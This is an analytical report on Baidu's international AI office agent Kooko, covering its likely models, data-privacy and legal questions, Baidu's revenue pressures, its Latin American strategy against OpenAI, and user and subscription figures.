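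Reusable workflows would go further than the Brazilian freelancer's standard proposal by also saving the procedure, so that a new brief could produce a new page, logo, video and deck in the same order. Kuku AI can already run tasks on a schedule, such as collecting popular topics from social media and writing a report on them. 李 says Baidu will keep improving Kooko's workflows, so an early version may already exist. Getting a procedure right matters more when it is repeated automatically, because an error in it will affect every later job.

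Local skills could improve accuracy the most. The Colombian founder needed company documents that fit Colombian law. A local lawyer helping to build a skill could specify which clauses to include and when to ask the user for more information. Baidu also plans to involve online influencers, who may be better at showing people how to use a skill than at checking whether it is correct.

Baidu is choosing what to build partly by watching its customers, as it did before the May rebuild. Lucia reports that in Europe the company is observing how people use Kooko before turning common patterns into features, plugins or packages of services.

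## Which AI models does Kooko use, and what happens to users' files?

Baidu has told reporters that Kooko can use different AI models from the Chinese version, but did not name them. One software directory links Kooko to Seedance 2.0 Mini, a video generator from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Kooko's privacy policy, terms of service and any list of its models could not be consulted, so it is unclear which company legally runs the service, where it stores files, whether it trains models on them and how users can delete them.

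### Clues about the models

According to the launch text kept by hunted.space, two American models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, impressed Oreate's product lead, Morris, in 2025. Morris did not say that Oreate ran on either. Developers often use the best models themselves and build their products on cheaper ones. Even if Oreate used Claude or Gemini at launch, its developers have had more than a year to switch.

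There are also hints that Kooko uses Baidu's own ERNIE models. *“人工智能+”成中国经济新引擎* (陈子帅, 杨沙沙 and 王冬, 2025), a Global Times article, quotes an unnamed person at Oreate who planned to take abroad AI capabilities already proven in China. Those capabilities could include ERNIE, but the description fits Baidu's slide-making software just as well. In November 2026, etnet reported, Robin Li said that Baidu would develop models and agents together so that the models suit the applications. Kooko would be an obvious place to do that, though he didn't mention it.

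The Seedance link comes from the directory Future Tools, which in August 2026 listed the Mini version of Seedance 2.0 as the model behind Oreate's video tool. This is weak evidence, but whoever compiled the entry probably took such a precise name from Oreate's website. Cloudflare's *Seedance 2.0*, a guide for software developers, describes the full version, which turns text, images, video clips and audio into video with matching sound. It accepts up to nine images, so a freelancer could supply a burger shop's logo, photographs of the food and the script together. "Mini" suggests a smaller, cheaper version, which may have tighter limits.

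Kooko probably uses several models. An agent can use an expensive model for difficult planning and a cheaper one for simple tasks such as shortening headings. The mix of models may also vary by region.

### What renting a model involves

A company that rents a model sends each request to the supplier's computers and pays for the amount of text or video they process. For language models, suppliers usually charge by the token, a piece of text often shorter than a word.

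Agents can cost much more to run than chatbots because the model may have to reread the earlier parts of a task at every step. Suppose a conversation lasts 17 turns, like the Colombian founder's, and each adds 5,000 tokens. The model would read 5,000 tokens in the first turn, 10,000 in the second and so on up to 85,000 in the last, for a total of 765,000. At $3 per million tokens, that costs about $2.30. If the agent takes ten steps in each turn and rereads everything each time, the cost rises to about $23, which is more than many people pay for a month of AI software. These numbers are invented, and suppliers often discount text the model has just read, but a company selling subscriptions still has good reason to use cheap models wherever it can. Baidu designs its own AI chips and models, so it may be able to run ERNIE for less than a supplier would charge for a similar model.

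Renting lets Baidu pick a good model for each kind of work without building one, but its rivals can rent the same model. ByteDance also offers Seedance 2.0 to paying users of CapCut, its own video editor, in Latin America and many other markets, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. A Brazilian freelancer who only wants a video could use CapCut instead, and might get a better model there than the Mini. Kooko is more useful to someone who needs the video to match a logo, a web page and a set of slides.

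A supplier can also raise its prices or withdraw a model. OpenAI, for example, was preparing to shut down its video generator, Sora, according to the DeepLearning.AI article. Baidu could put another model into the harness, but the new one may respond differently to the same instructions, so Adam Wen's team might have to redo some of its fine-tuning of the slides.

### Can Baidu buy American models?

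Baidu almost certainly can't buy Claude. In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies controlled from China. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explains that such companies had been using subsidiaries in other countries to get around its existing rules. The ban covers any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies in places Anthropic doesn't serve, according to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns*. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) confirms that the ban includes overseas operations.

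Baidu has its headquarters in Beijing, so running Kooko through a subsidiary in, say, Singapore would not get around Anthropic's ban. Anthropic announced the ban three weeks before Oreate appeared on Product Hunt. Morris may well have used Claude before then, but if Oreate itself ran on Claude, Baidu should have had to replace Claude.

It is unclear how many Chinese-owned companies the ban affected. Nicholas Cook, a lawyer who has worked on AI in China, expected the ban to have a modest commercial effect because these companies were already choosing Chinese models. But an Anthropic executive put the effect on revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", which suggests some were using Claude heavily.

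OpenAI and Google have been more willing to sell. Both confirmed in July 2026 that they supply advanced AI to the Singapore units of Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, according to *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (Constantin, 2026). Google defended its sales by citing "strong protections", according to *Google highlights 'strong protections' amid AI sales to Chinese subsidiaries* (Combs, 2026). So Baidu had a way to get American models for Kooko, though that doesn't mean Kooko uses them. Constantin regards the sales as a gap in US export controls. If Washington closed it, OpenAI and Google would have to stop selling to these units.

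| Company | Can it supply Baidu? | Known link with Kooko |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its ban almost certainly covers Baidu | Morris praised Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025 |
| Google | Confirmed sales to Baidu's Singapore unit in July 2026 | Morris praised Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 |
| OpenAI | Confirmed sales to Baidu's Singapore unit in July 2026 | None known |
| ByteDance | Other companies can rent Seedance 2.0 | A directory lists Seedance 2.0 Mini as the video model |
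| Baidu | Makes ERNIE itself | None confirmed |

Governments can also cut off a model without much notice. The US temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's most advanced models in the early summer of 2026. In Business Standard's *Why China's AI model export rethink may force India to revisit AI*, Thomas Vallianeth, a partner at the Indian law firm Trilegal, called access to models "a supply-chain risk" and expected companies to start buying from more than one region. In the newspaper column *US Anthropic ban is best advert for Chinese AI*, Lo (2026) argued that the restriction drew attention to China's open-source models, which other companies can download and run themselves.

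Baidu is better protected than a small company that depends on one American supplier, because it could fall back on its own ERNIE models. But Business Standard reported that China was considering limits on foreign access to its leading models. Depending on their wording, those limits could also apply to Chinese companies' products abroad.

### Where a user's files might go

The choice of models also affects privacy, since a model has to receive the material it works on. If the café owner asks for a chart, the agent may send some of the sales figures to a language model, and if another company runs that model, it receives the figures too. Sometimes requests also go through an intermediary. Cloudflare labels Seedance 2.0 "proxied", which suggests that Cloudflare passes requests on to someone else instead of running the model itself.

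The documentation for CREAO, an unrelated AI product, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, MiniMax and xAI as the AI providers that receive users' conversations and files. CREAO also promises not to train AI models on customers' data and says it stores the data in the United States. A similar page for Kooko would answer most of the questions about its models and privacy.

Because Kooko has memory and connectors, it may hold much more of a person's work than a chatbot does. Some of that work is about other people. The French estate agent may have entered clients' addresses, and the Colombian founder's company documents probably named the other shareholders. Baidu also plans to give each user a persistent sandbox, which could add still more.

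Someone deciding whether to give Kooko such files needs to know which company is responsible for them. This isn't always obvious with Chinese products. For Moonshot AI's assistant Kimi, the *Terms of Service* (2026) name a company registered in Singapore as the customer's contracting party. But the *Kimi Privacy Policy* (2026) names a Beijing company and commits it to following Chinese data law. The two documents may cover different versions of Kimi, but a customer who read only the terms could easily misunderstand who handles their data.

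Deleting a contract from Kooko may leave behind any notes Kooko made from it or slides it copied parts into. A supplier may also have its own copy. Under its separate policy, *How we save and protect your personal information*, Baidu AI Cloud keeps personal information while a customer uses the service and until the time limit for related legal claims has passed. It then deletes the information or makes it anonymous. Kooko's rules may be quite different, so its customers shouldn't rely on that policy.

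Many people will also want to know whether Baidu trains models on their work, since information is much harder to remove from a trained model than from a folder. American companies commonly use customers' data to improve their products too. For example, OpenAI's *EU privacy policy* allows it to use personal data to improve and develop its services. If Kooko does the same, it matters whether users can refuse and whether the permission covers connected files as well as chats.

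### What European and Brazilian law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and Brazil's equivalent, the LGPD, both apply to foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU or Brazil, respectively. Baidu therefore can't avoid either law just by running Kooko from China or Singapore.

Both laws require a company to have a legal reason for using personal data, such as the person's consent or the need to carry out a contract. The company must explain what it does with the data, keep it secure, and let people see and correct their own information. People can also ask for deletion in many situations, though a company may be legally required to keep some records.

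Both laws also restrict transfers abroad. The European Commission hasn't recognised China as giving personal data equivalent protection, so a company that sends data there from the EU normally needs another safeguard, usually standard contract terms that bind the recipient to European rules. CREAO uses these terms for data it moves from the EU to the United States. The sender also has to consider whether the receiving country's law would prevent the recipient from following those terms, which is the difficult part of sending data to China.

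GDPR fines can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. In Brazil, fines can reach 2% of the company's revenue in the country, up to 50 million reais for each violation.

Kooko's customers can have legal duties too. The French estate agent decides why to collect clients' details and would normally need a contract setting out how Kooko may handle them. The Brazilian burger shop would also have duties if its new landing page collected names and phone numbers for orders. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Sites*, a guide for people who build websites with ChatGPT, explains that in the EU, the UK, Brazil and some US states, people who provide personal data through a website have a right to know how its owner will use it. The same applies to sites made with Kooko, so a freelancer who sells them should probably ask who will write the privacy notice.

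### How regulators have treated Chinese companies

In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data through its chatbot. The authority had asked which data DeepSeek collected, where it stored them and whether it used them for training. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority rejected this argument. Baidu would find it hard to argue the same for Kooko, since it openly sells the product in Europe and has publicised a French customer.

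Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined TikTok €530 million in May 2025, mostly because staff in China could access European users' data remotely. The commission found that TikTok had not shown the data would have protection equivalent to the EU's. TikTok disagreed, said the Chinese authorities had never asked it for European users' data, and planned to appeal. The case matters for Kooko because it concerned access from China as well as storage there. Baidu could face the same objection if it kept European files on a server in Frankfurt but engineers in Beijing could open them.

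### Baidu's assurance and the case against it

Wen told Lucia that Baidu applies the same approach to security and privacy in every market. Baidu also stresses that Kooko reads private files only with the user's authorisation. Wen did not say which standard Baidu uses. If it follows the strictest law everywhere, a Brazilian freelancer would get the protections that Europeans have, but Baidu could also apply a weaker standard to everyone.

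Critics of Chinese AI companies worry more about what the Chinese government can make a company do than about the company's intentions. When Anthropic announced its ban, it argued that Chinese law can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that companies would find it hard to refuse even when operating abroad. If that is right, neither a Singapore subsidiary nor a sincere promise from Baidu would fully protect a customer's files.

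Anthropic competes with Baidu, however, and was writing about Chinese-controlled companies in general. It offered no evidence that Baidu had handed over files from Oreate. American companies can also receive legal orders for customers' data, including data stored abroad, so choosing an American product does not remove the risk of government access. The burger shop's menu is not very sensitive. The estate agent has more to lose, and could try Kooko with invented addresses before deciding whether to give it real ones.

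## Why is Baidu selling it abroad, and why start in Latin America?

Baidu needs new sources of income because its advertising revenue in China is falling quickly. Selling office software subscriptions abroad could become one, though Kooko is probably still tiny compared with the rest of the company. Baidu is investing most heavily in Latin America, especially Brazil and Colombia, where Adam Wen sees millions of self-employed people who need cheap, quick help with their work. OpenAI wants many of the same customers, and it opened a commercial operation in Brazil less than four weeks before Baidu announced Kooko.

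### Baidu's falling advertising income

Baidu (2026) reported that its online marketing revenue fell 22% from a year earlier to 12.6 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026, while revenue from its AI business grew 49% to 13.6 billion yuan. The two figures overlap because they come from different ways of dividing the same 26 billion yuan of revenue. Both appear to include the 2.3 billion yuan from "AI-native marketing services".

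Baidu (2026) reported that the decline in advertising eased slightly to 19% in the second quarter but returned to 22% in the third.

| Revenue, billion yuan | Q3 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online marketing | 15.3 | 12.6 | 13.1 | 11.9 |
| AI business, total | 9.6 | 13.6 | 12.5 | 13.2 |
| AI cloud (part of the AI business) | 4.2 | 8.8 | 7.3 | 8.2 |
| AI applications (part of the AI business) | 2.6 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.6 |

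Outlook Business' *Chinese Tech Giant Baidu’s AI Business Grows 25%* blames weak consumer spending and the long slump in Chinese property, which led businesses to cut their marketing budgets. Baidu also cites its decision to improve its search engine, which it is rebuilding around AI, before trying to earn more from it. Monthly users of the main Baidu app also fell about 8%, from 655 million in March 2026 to 604 million in September.

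Almost all the growth in Baidu's AI business comes from renting out computing power. Between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, cloud revenue rose by 4.0 billion yuan, more than the 3.6 billion by which the whole AI business grew. Revenue from AI applications was flat. Baidu includes Wenku and Netdisk in that category, so Kooko's subscriptions presumably count there too. Baidu doesn't publish a breakdown, so Kooko could be growing fast while another application declines.

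The group that makes Kooko therefore has a good reason to look abroad. Wenku and Netdisk already reach a large share of internet users in China, where competition is fierce. 李 reports that Wang Ying thinks Kooko faces less pressure overseas, even against the giants, than Baidu's office products face at home. Wang and Wen explained the expansion by pointing to the market for office software, so the link with falling advertising is an inference, though a fairly obvious one.

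Baidu's results contain little about Kooko. The highlights for the first two quarters of 2026 included improvements to GenFlow but didn't mention Oreate. The third-quarter highlights, published eight weeks after Oreate became Kooko, don't mention Kooko either. They do include the workplace agent DuMate and a 60.7% rise in "AI DAU penetration" at Wenku and Netdisk, presumably the share of daily users who use the AI features. etnet's long report on management's comments about the quarter covers cloud computing, chips and AI search but not Kooko. Companies usually tell investors about a new product once it earns a significant amount, so Kooko's revenue is probably still small.

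Baidu can afford to wait, since it had 133 billion yuan in net cash at the end of September, according to etnet. But in the third quarter it spent 7.35 billion yuan on equipment and other long-term assets, nearly double the amount a year earlier, and its operating profit was only 626 million yuan. Haijian He, the finance chief, expects profits to stay under pressure in the near term. Kooko's team has to compete for money with the cloud business, whose customers often pay in advance.

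### Baidu's other products abroad

Kooko is one of several products that Baidu has taken overseas in the past year or so. In February 2026 Baidu launched BaiduWiki, an international version of its online encyclopedia. Its AI agents translate selected Chinese entries, and the site opened with a million translated entries, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】百度一日兩大動作，推出「全球搜」及國際版BaiduWiki* (2026). Baidu wants the site to become an authoritative source on Chinese culture for foreigners. The first five languages were English, French, Spanish, Russian and Japanese, so it was available in Colombia's main language but not Brazil's.

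Two other products, Yijing and the app builder MeDo, are closer to Kooko. Yijing creates "digital humans", realistic computer-generated presenters that can sell goods in a livestream around the clock. It also writes scripts and edits videos, and it works in 12 languages. Baidu announced an international edition in May. A Brazilian shop owner could use Kooko to make a website and a promotional video, or use MeDo for an ordering app and Yijing for the video. Baidu may eventually have to explain to small businesses which of the three they need.

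The robotaxi service, Apollo Go, is the most visible part of the expansion. By October 2026 it had reached 30 cities, including those in China. Its driverless cars carry paying passengers in Dubai, where it doubled its fleet in the third quarter. It has also tested cars in London with Uber and Lyft, and in Switzerland with the bus company PostBus.

In its 2026 results, Baidu lists no Latin American locations for Apollo Go, its robotaxi service. It therefore seems to have chosen the region for Kooko specifically, rather than as part of a company-wide push. A robotaxi service needs permits, cars and usually a partner in every new city, whereas Baidu can sell an online subscription in most countries at once and then invest where people use it.

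### Wen's argument for Latin America

According to Wen, Baidu is focusing its overseas investment on Latin America, including Brazil and Colombia, while still building a core group of users in North America and Europe. He expects the main customers to be office staff inside companies, as in China, and self-employed people, whom the Chinese technology industry now often calls OPCs ("one-person companies"). The Latin American plan depends mostly on the self-employed.

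李 explains the demand with an example. In China, scanning the QR code on a café table usually opens a standard ordering page. In São Paulo or Rio de Janeiro, it is more likely to open a web page the café made itself or the owner's Instagram account. 李 says, without giving a source, that more than 70% of small merchants in Brazil find customers through social media.

Those merchants regularly need new pictures, short videos and web pages, and they don't pay much for them. The burger shop's order was worth about $97. A freelancer can't hire a designer and a video editor with that, so software that does both jobs passably could easily be worth a subscription. A large company needs it less, because it may already employ a designer.

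Wen also told Lucia that people in Brazil and Colombia care less about a product's brand than about whether it understands their situation and gives them useful results at the right speed and cost. If so, it matters less that few Brazilian freelancers are likely to have heard of Baidu. Wen said that many of Kooko's paying customers also use ChatGPT or Claude, and pick whichever seems better for the step they are working on.

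That is encouraging for Baidu because it means ChatGPT users will pay for a second product, but they may not keep paying for both. People who watch their costs have good reason to cancel one of two similar subscriptions after a slow month, and they will probably keep the one they use most. Wen gave no figures for how long these customers stay.

Baidu is also looking at whether Kooko can help self-employed people earn more, Lucia reports. This seems a better test than time saved, because a freelancer who finishes a job in half the time but finds no extra work ends up poorer by the price of the subscription. Freelancers could also lose clients if Kooko works very well, since the burger shop could subscribe and make its own landing page.

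### Other Chinese companies in Brazil

Baidu is following other Chinese online platforms abroad. The Irish Times' *Moving to a new beat* (2026) describes platforms that struggle to make a profit at home, where price wars have cut margins, and so expand into Southeast Asia, the Middle East and Latin America. Many avoid the United States and the European Union because large retailers already dominate there. Brazil appeals to them because it is a big country with a growing middle class that lives mostly in the larger cities.

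The article is about delivery, shopping and transport, but 李 makes much the same argument about office software. He says North America is too crowded, while Latin America is still a "blue ocean", a market with few competitors.

The success of DiDi, the Chinese ride-hailing company, in Brazil supports Wen's view of brands. DiDi has 55 million active users there and 40% of the ride-hailing market, second only to Uber, according to The Irish Times. However, it entered in 2018 by buying a local operator, which gave it drivers and passengers from the start, while Kooko has had to find its own users.

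The food delivery company Meituan, which trades as Keeta in Brazil, announced a $1 billion investment there, and it and its rivals are spending heavily to sign up restaurants. Baidu can try out Brazil for far less because it doesn't need couriers or exclusive contracts with restaurants. The low cost also makes it easy for others to follow, and Alibaba is already targeting Latin America, among other regions, with its own office agent.

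Baidu may have chosen Latin America only during 2026, since Baidu Wenku's January list of places with strong interest in Oreate did not include the region. Subscriptions from Brazil and Colombia may have grown after that, or Wen's team may have studied the labour market and then begun to advertise there. The first explanation would be better evidence for the strategy, because it would mean customers had come without much persuasion.

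### How large is the market?

Wen supports his argument with three figures, which 李 reports without naming their sources. Brazil has about 26 million self-employed people, a large share of its workers. In Colombia, 70% of people surveyed know someone who is starting a business, and 40% of early-stage founders work alone.

The Brazilian figure of 26 million self-employed people is the most important, but it probably overstates the market for Kooko. The self-employed normally include taxi drivers, street vendors, builders and small farmers as well as designers and consultants. A hairdresser might want a short video for Instagram, but most drivers have no use for a slide deck. Many of the 26 million also earn too little to pay for software every month.

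To raise Baidu's revenue from AI applications by 10%, Kooko would have to bring in another 260 million yuan (about $39 million) a quarter. At a hypothetical price of $10 a month, that would take roughly 1.3 million subscribers, equal to 5% of all self-employed people in Brazil, including farmers and taxi drivers. Some subscribers could come from other countries, but Baidu would still need a great many freelancers to make up for even a small part of its lost advertising revenue.

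A country can reach the 70% figure even if few of its people are starting businesses. Suppose 6% of adults are starting one and each person knows 20 others well enough to have heard about it. If founders are spread evenly, the chance of knowing at least one is 1 − 0.94²⁰, or about 71%. The figure still suggests that people in Colombia often hear about new businesses, which could help word of a useful tool spread.

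Both Colombian figures resemble results from the Global Entrepreneurship Monitor, an international survey that asks people whether they know someone who has recently started a business. It counts founders as early-stage if they are setting up a business or have run one for less than three and a half years. If Wen used the same definition, his 40% covers only new founders and excludes people who have worked alone for a decade.

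Wen also gave no equivalent figure for Mexico, Spain or the United States, so the 40% supports the claim that Colombia has plenty of solo founders, but not that it has more than other countries. New businesses can be unreliable subscribers too. A founder may need a prototype, a pitch and company documents in the first month, then very little unless the business survives and grows. The Brazilian freelancer is probably a better customer for Baidu than the Colombian founder, because the freelancer needs new material for every client.

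### What localisation involves

Wen says localisation means more than translating the product. His clearest example is his team's work on simpler slides and local colours. Without it, a Brazilian freelancer would have to remove decoration from each deck before sending it to a client, and might reasonably decide that a blank template was quicker.

Some local differences affect whether the agent's work is correct. Brazilians and Colombians commonly write one thousand five hundred as 1.500, which a spreadsheet with American settings would read as one and a half. An agent that made this mistake with a restaurant's takings could produce charts that look normal but are wrong by a factor of a thousand. An agent for Brazil should also account for the differences between Brazilian and European Portuguese, and for the many customers who expect to pay through Pix, the central bank's instant payment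 system. These are examples of what adapting the agent could include, and Baidu has not announced them as features.

More generally, Baidu says it wants to combine Kooko's abilities with local tools, industry experience and working methods so that the product develops different uses in each market, etnet reported in September. Baidu says people already use Kooko in finance, education, online retail, business operations and social media publishing. Each field needs different local knowledge. An online retailer in Bogotá needs product pages with prices in Colombian pesos, while a teacher there needs lessons that follow the national curriculum.

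Baidu plans to supply this knowledge mainly through local skills. Besides experts and influencers, it wants help from what Chinese marketers call "key opinion consumers", ordinary customers with smaller followings that trust their recommendations. That approach suits a market where small businesses already find customers on social media. A designer in Rio with 5,000 followers could turn her method for making restaurant menus into a skill and show it in a video, which would give Baidu both a feature and an advertisement. But she would also be giving her method to competitors, so she would need a reason to share it, such as a payment each time someone used the skill.

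Data may be harder to localise than design. Lucia points out that Baidu can probably export its agent technology more easily than the advantage it gets from data at home. A Chinese sales contract or school report from Wenku is of little use to someone in Medellín. In response, Baidu emphasises local data, languages and habits, and lets Kooko build up context from each customer's own files. The benefits would come slowly, with few visible to a new customer in the first month of a subscription.

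Time zones and language are practical problems too. Brazil is 11 hours behind China, so if a freelancer in São Paulo can't open a presentation at three in the afternoon, it is two in the morning in Beijing. An employee of a Chinese online delivery service who is helping to launch a new service in Brazil told the Irish Times about working there from eight in the morning until two the next morning, partly because of the time difference. Baidu will need support staff in the region or people willing to work at night, and some who speak Portuguese and Spanish.

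Baidu is selling Kooko in Latin America partly as research, and Lucia describes the region as a place to test it with large groups of freelancers and self-employed people. Some lessons from Brazil should be useful elsewhere, since a freelance designer in Lisbon also has to send proposals and make short videos. They will help less with large European companies, which care more about permissions, security checks and links to the software they already own.

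### OpenAI in Brazil

The strongest evidence against the "blue ocean" comes from OpenAI, Baidu's biggest rival in Latin America. On August 27, 2026, OpenAI announced a team in São Paulo to work with Brazilian businesses, developers and public institutions (OpenAI, 2026). Brazil is already one of ChatGPT's three largest markets by weekly users. The number of users there has nearly doubled in a year, and they send about 215 million messages a day.

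Much of this activity is the kind of work Baidu wants Kooko to do. In June, 35% of the messages OpenAI classified from individual accounts in Brazil were about work, compared with 30% worldwide. In 53% of those Brazilian work messages, or nearly 19% of all the classified messages from Brazil, users asked ChatGPT to complete a task or produce something, such as a proposal, an analysis or marketing material. If the rest of the country's messages are similar, Brazilians ask ChatGPT to do a piece of work about 40 million times a day.

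OpenAI's customer stories are much like those in Baidu's presentation. Lina Prades, a jewellery designer, first used ChatGPT for social media posts, then for advertising, pricing, stock and production. She has no technical background but built two management apps. She uses one every day, and the other might become a product for other jewellers, like the Colombian founder's financial app. Ariane Santos, who runs a food business called Tapioca da Ari, uses ChatGPT to refine her menus and write to customers.

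OpenAI, like Baidu, chose its examples to promote its product, but OpenAI's examples support half of Wen's argument. Self-employed Brazilians want AI to help with marketing, design and simple software, and some use it in their daily work. His claim that they care little about brands fits less well with ChatGPT's popularity, although many may have chosen it because it was free to try and gave good results.

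OpenAI is also targeting small businesses directly. It is working with a Brazilian partner, Estímulo, to develop free training for their owners, which is designed for mobile phones and covers marketing, sales, customer service, finance and management. Owners who learn to write proposals and plan a budget with ChatGPT in that course will need a clear reason to pay Baidu for another tool. Kooko's best chance may be with jobs that need several matching files, or with people who have tried ChatGPT and disliked its slides.

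OpenAI also has an advantage with developers. Brazil has the second-largest number of developers using OpenAI's models in their own products. Some of them will build tools for Brazilian shops and freelancers, and they already know the language, the tax rules and the customers. At a one-day OpenAI competition in São Paulo, the winning team made a working prototype that lets small-business owners describe their business by voice, then looks for government contracts they could bid for. Baidu would need a local expert to build a skill like that for Kooko.

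Baidu may have an easier time in Colombia, at least until OpenAI or another rival makes a similar effort there. But Colombia has only about a quarter of Brazil's population, and a Spanish-language product for Colombian freelancers would have to compete with products made for Mexico and Spain.

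## How many people use and pay for Kooko, and how well does it work?

Baidu says that more than 10 million people outside China have used Kooko. It has not said how many use it in a typical month, how many pay, or how much they pay in total. Two Chinese tests of office agents, both from the second half of 2026, cover other Baidu products, so they give only indirect evidence of how well Kooko works. Customers have left a few public comments, mostly positive, and some complaints about billing.

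### Users and paying customers

The 10 million figure appears to be a running total rather than a monthly one. Baidu's announcement could be true whether one million or five million of those people used Kooko in September. Baidu also hasn't said whether people need an account to count as users.

Kooko grew from 1.2 million users in November 2025 to 10 million in September 2026, an average of about 24% a month. These two totals aren't enough to confirm 紫牛新闻's description of the growth as exponential, because Kooko could have gained most of those users in a single burst, for instance after an advertising campaign.

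Baidu has paying customers in 197 countries and regions, according to Lucia. The United Nations has 193 members, so Baidu must be counting some territories too. The figure suggests that people almost anywhere can find Kooko and pay for it. But one customer in each place would be enough to reach 197, so the figure doesn't show how many subscribers Kooko has in Brazil and Colombia, where Baidu is investing most.

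Baidu also said at the launch that 72% of conversations in Kooko lead directly to a deliverable, 李 reports. People therefore seem to use it mainly to make things, as Baidu intended. But the figure includes conversations that produce files nobody uses. If a freelancer asks for a restaurant menu in two separate conversations, rejects both versions and makes the menu by hand, both conversations still count as leading to a deliverable. A conversation in which a café owner asks which of two charts is clearer doesn't count, even if Kooko answers well.

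Baidu gave no earlier percentage, so it is unclear whether the May rebuild made a difference. It would help to know how many of the files people download or send to someone, and how much they edit them first.

In May, Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, proposed that the industry count "daily active agents", meaning agents at work and delivering results on a given day. He said that tokens measure cost rather than value, according to Baidu. Baidu's September figures for Kooko did not include this count. It would show how much work people give Kooko, though it might also include agents producing work that nobody wants.

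### Subscription income

Kooko's annual recurring revenue (ARR) rose 50% in the month before the launch, but Baidu did not give the starting figure. ARR could have grown from $100,000 to $150,000, which might pay for one or two engineers, or from $10 million to $15 million, in which case Kooko was already a respectable business.

A small product can easily grow 50% in a month, but it can't do so for long. Twelve such months would multiply Kooko's ARR by about 130, from $10 million to $1.3 billion, which is not far below what all of Baidu's AI applications together earn now.

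Many things could cause one good month, such as a discount, an advertising campaign or a new annual plan. Founders who subscribe just long enough to write an investor pitch would also raise the ARR for a while. The desktop client and mobile app probably don't explain the good month, because Baidu introduced them at the same event where it gave the figure.

The increase may mean that a larger share of users now pay. If the number of users grew by the average 24% that month, subscription income per user rose by about a fifth. That would fit Adam Wen's remark that more people paid after the May rebuild. But the number of users may have grown much faster than usual that month.

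If, hypothetically, 1% of Kooko's 10 million users paid $10 a month, its ARR would be $12 million. That is about 20 million yuan a quarter, less than 1% of the 2.6 billion yuan that Baidu's AI applications brought in during the third quarter of 2026. Raising that revenue by 10% would take 1.3 million subscribers at the same price, or 13% of everyone who has ever used Kooko. Many online services with a free version convert a far smaller share of their users to paying customers.

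### How Baidu reached 40 million

Baidu's largest figure, more than 40 million monthly users, combines Kuku AI and Kooko. It covers only office work, and most of the users come from China. About 10 million people had tried Kooko by that month, so it could account for at most about 10 million of the total, or one million if a tenth of those people used it that month.

Baidu has published several totals for overlapping groups of products, so they are easy to confuse. The table also includes figures for two other Chinese office agents, Tencent's WorkBuddy and Baidu Buddy (百度搭子), which is probably the Chinese name of Baidu's DuMate.

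| Month in 2026 | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| April | More than 100 million | Monthly users of GenFlow for any purpose |
| June | 20.97 million | Visits to WorkBuddy |
| July | 11.15 million | Active users of WorkBuddy |
| July | About 6.7 million | Estimated active users of Baidu Buddy |
| August | More than 25 million | Monthly users of Baidu's AI office products |
| September | More than 40 million | Monthly users of Kuku AI and Kooko for office work |
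| September | More than 10 million | People outside China who have used Kooko, with no month given |

The 25 million figure presumably leaves out people who used GenFlow for something Baidu doesn't consider office work, perhaps to sort their photographs in Netdisk, so the fall from 100 million doesn't mean that Baidu lost users. Baidu hasn't explained what it counts as office work, so it's unclear whether the figure includes a student who summarises a textbook chapter.

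The rise from 25 million to 40 million is harder to explain, because it took only 38 days. Part of it may come from adding Kooko's users, if the August figure covered only China. Baidu had also just released the standalone Kuku AI apps, which may have attracted new users. Many students and teachers use Wenku, and the Chinese school year begins in September. Baidu may also have changed its definition of office use. It hasn't published a breakdown, so readers can infer little about Kooko from the 60% growth.

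### Is Baidu first in AI office work?

etnet reports that the 40 million monthly users put Baidu first in the industry. It doesn't name the product in second place or say who compared them. Baidu had already claimed in August to have the largest general-purpose AI office platform, on the strength of its 25 million, as China Daily reported.

Tencent can also claim first place. WorkBuddy led a ranking of Chinese desktop office agents with 20.97 million visits in June, more than the next two products combined, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】報告：騰訊WorkBuddy單月訪問量達2097萬次，領跑辦公智能體市場* (2026). In its first-quarter results, Tencent also called WorkBuddy the most popular AI productivity agent in China by daily active accounts.

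*字節整軍挺進AI辦公戰局* (2026), a report from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, puts WorkBuddy's active users at 11.15 million in July. It also cites the research firm Analysys, which counted just over 60 million visits in June across 17 desktop agents. WorkBuddy therefore received about a third of them. Someone who opens an agent every working day makes more than 20 visits a month, so the number of visits is higher than the number of users.

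The ranking depends mostly on whether use inside Wenku and Netdisk counts. If one in ten of their nearly 300 million monthly users tried an AI office feature, Baidu would have nearly 30 million monthly AI office users without counting Kuku AI or Kooko. Someone might open Netdisk to find a contract, notice a button for turning it into slides, and press it. People who use WorkBuddy on a computer, by contrast, have usually decided to download it.

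If Baidu's count left out Wenku and Netdisk users, WorkBuddy might well be ahead. WorkBuddy had 11.15 million monthly users in July, and Baidu hasn't said how many Kuku AI's standalone apps and Kooko have. Baidu didn't launch the standalone version of Kuku AI until August 14, so it couldn't have ranked high among desktop agents in June with that product.

Baidu's figure of 40 million is a reasonable estimate of how many people its tools reach, since a slide deck is just as useful whether an agent made it in Wenku or in a separate app. But it is a poor guide to how many people chose a Baidu agent over a rival. It is especially poor for Kooko, because Wenku and Netdisk are much less well known outside China, and Baidu can't rely on 300 million people there noticing a new feature in an app they already use.

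### Estimates from outside Baidu

The best independent sign of Kooko's popularity is from when it was called Oreate. At the end of January 2026, Oreate's website ranked 40,895th in the world on Tranco, which combines several lists of popular websites. URLert, a service that checks web addresses for security risks, reported the rank on its *Threat Investigation* page.

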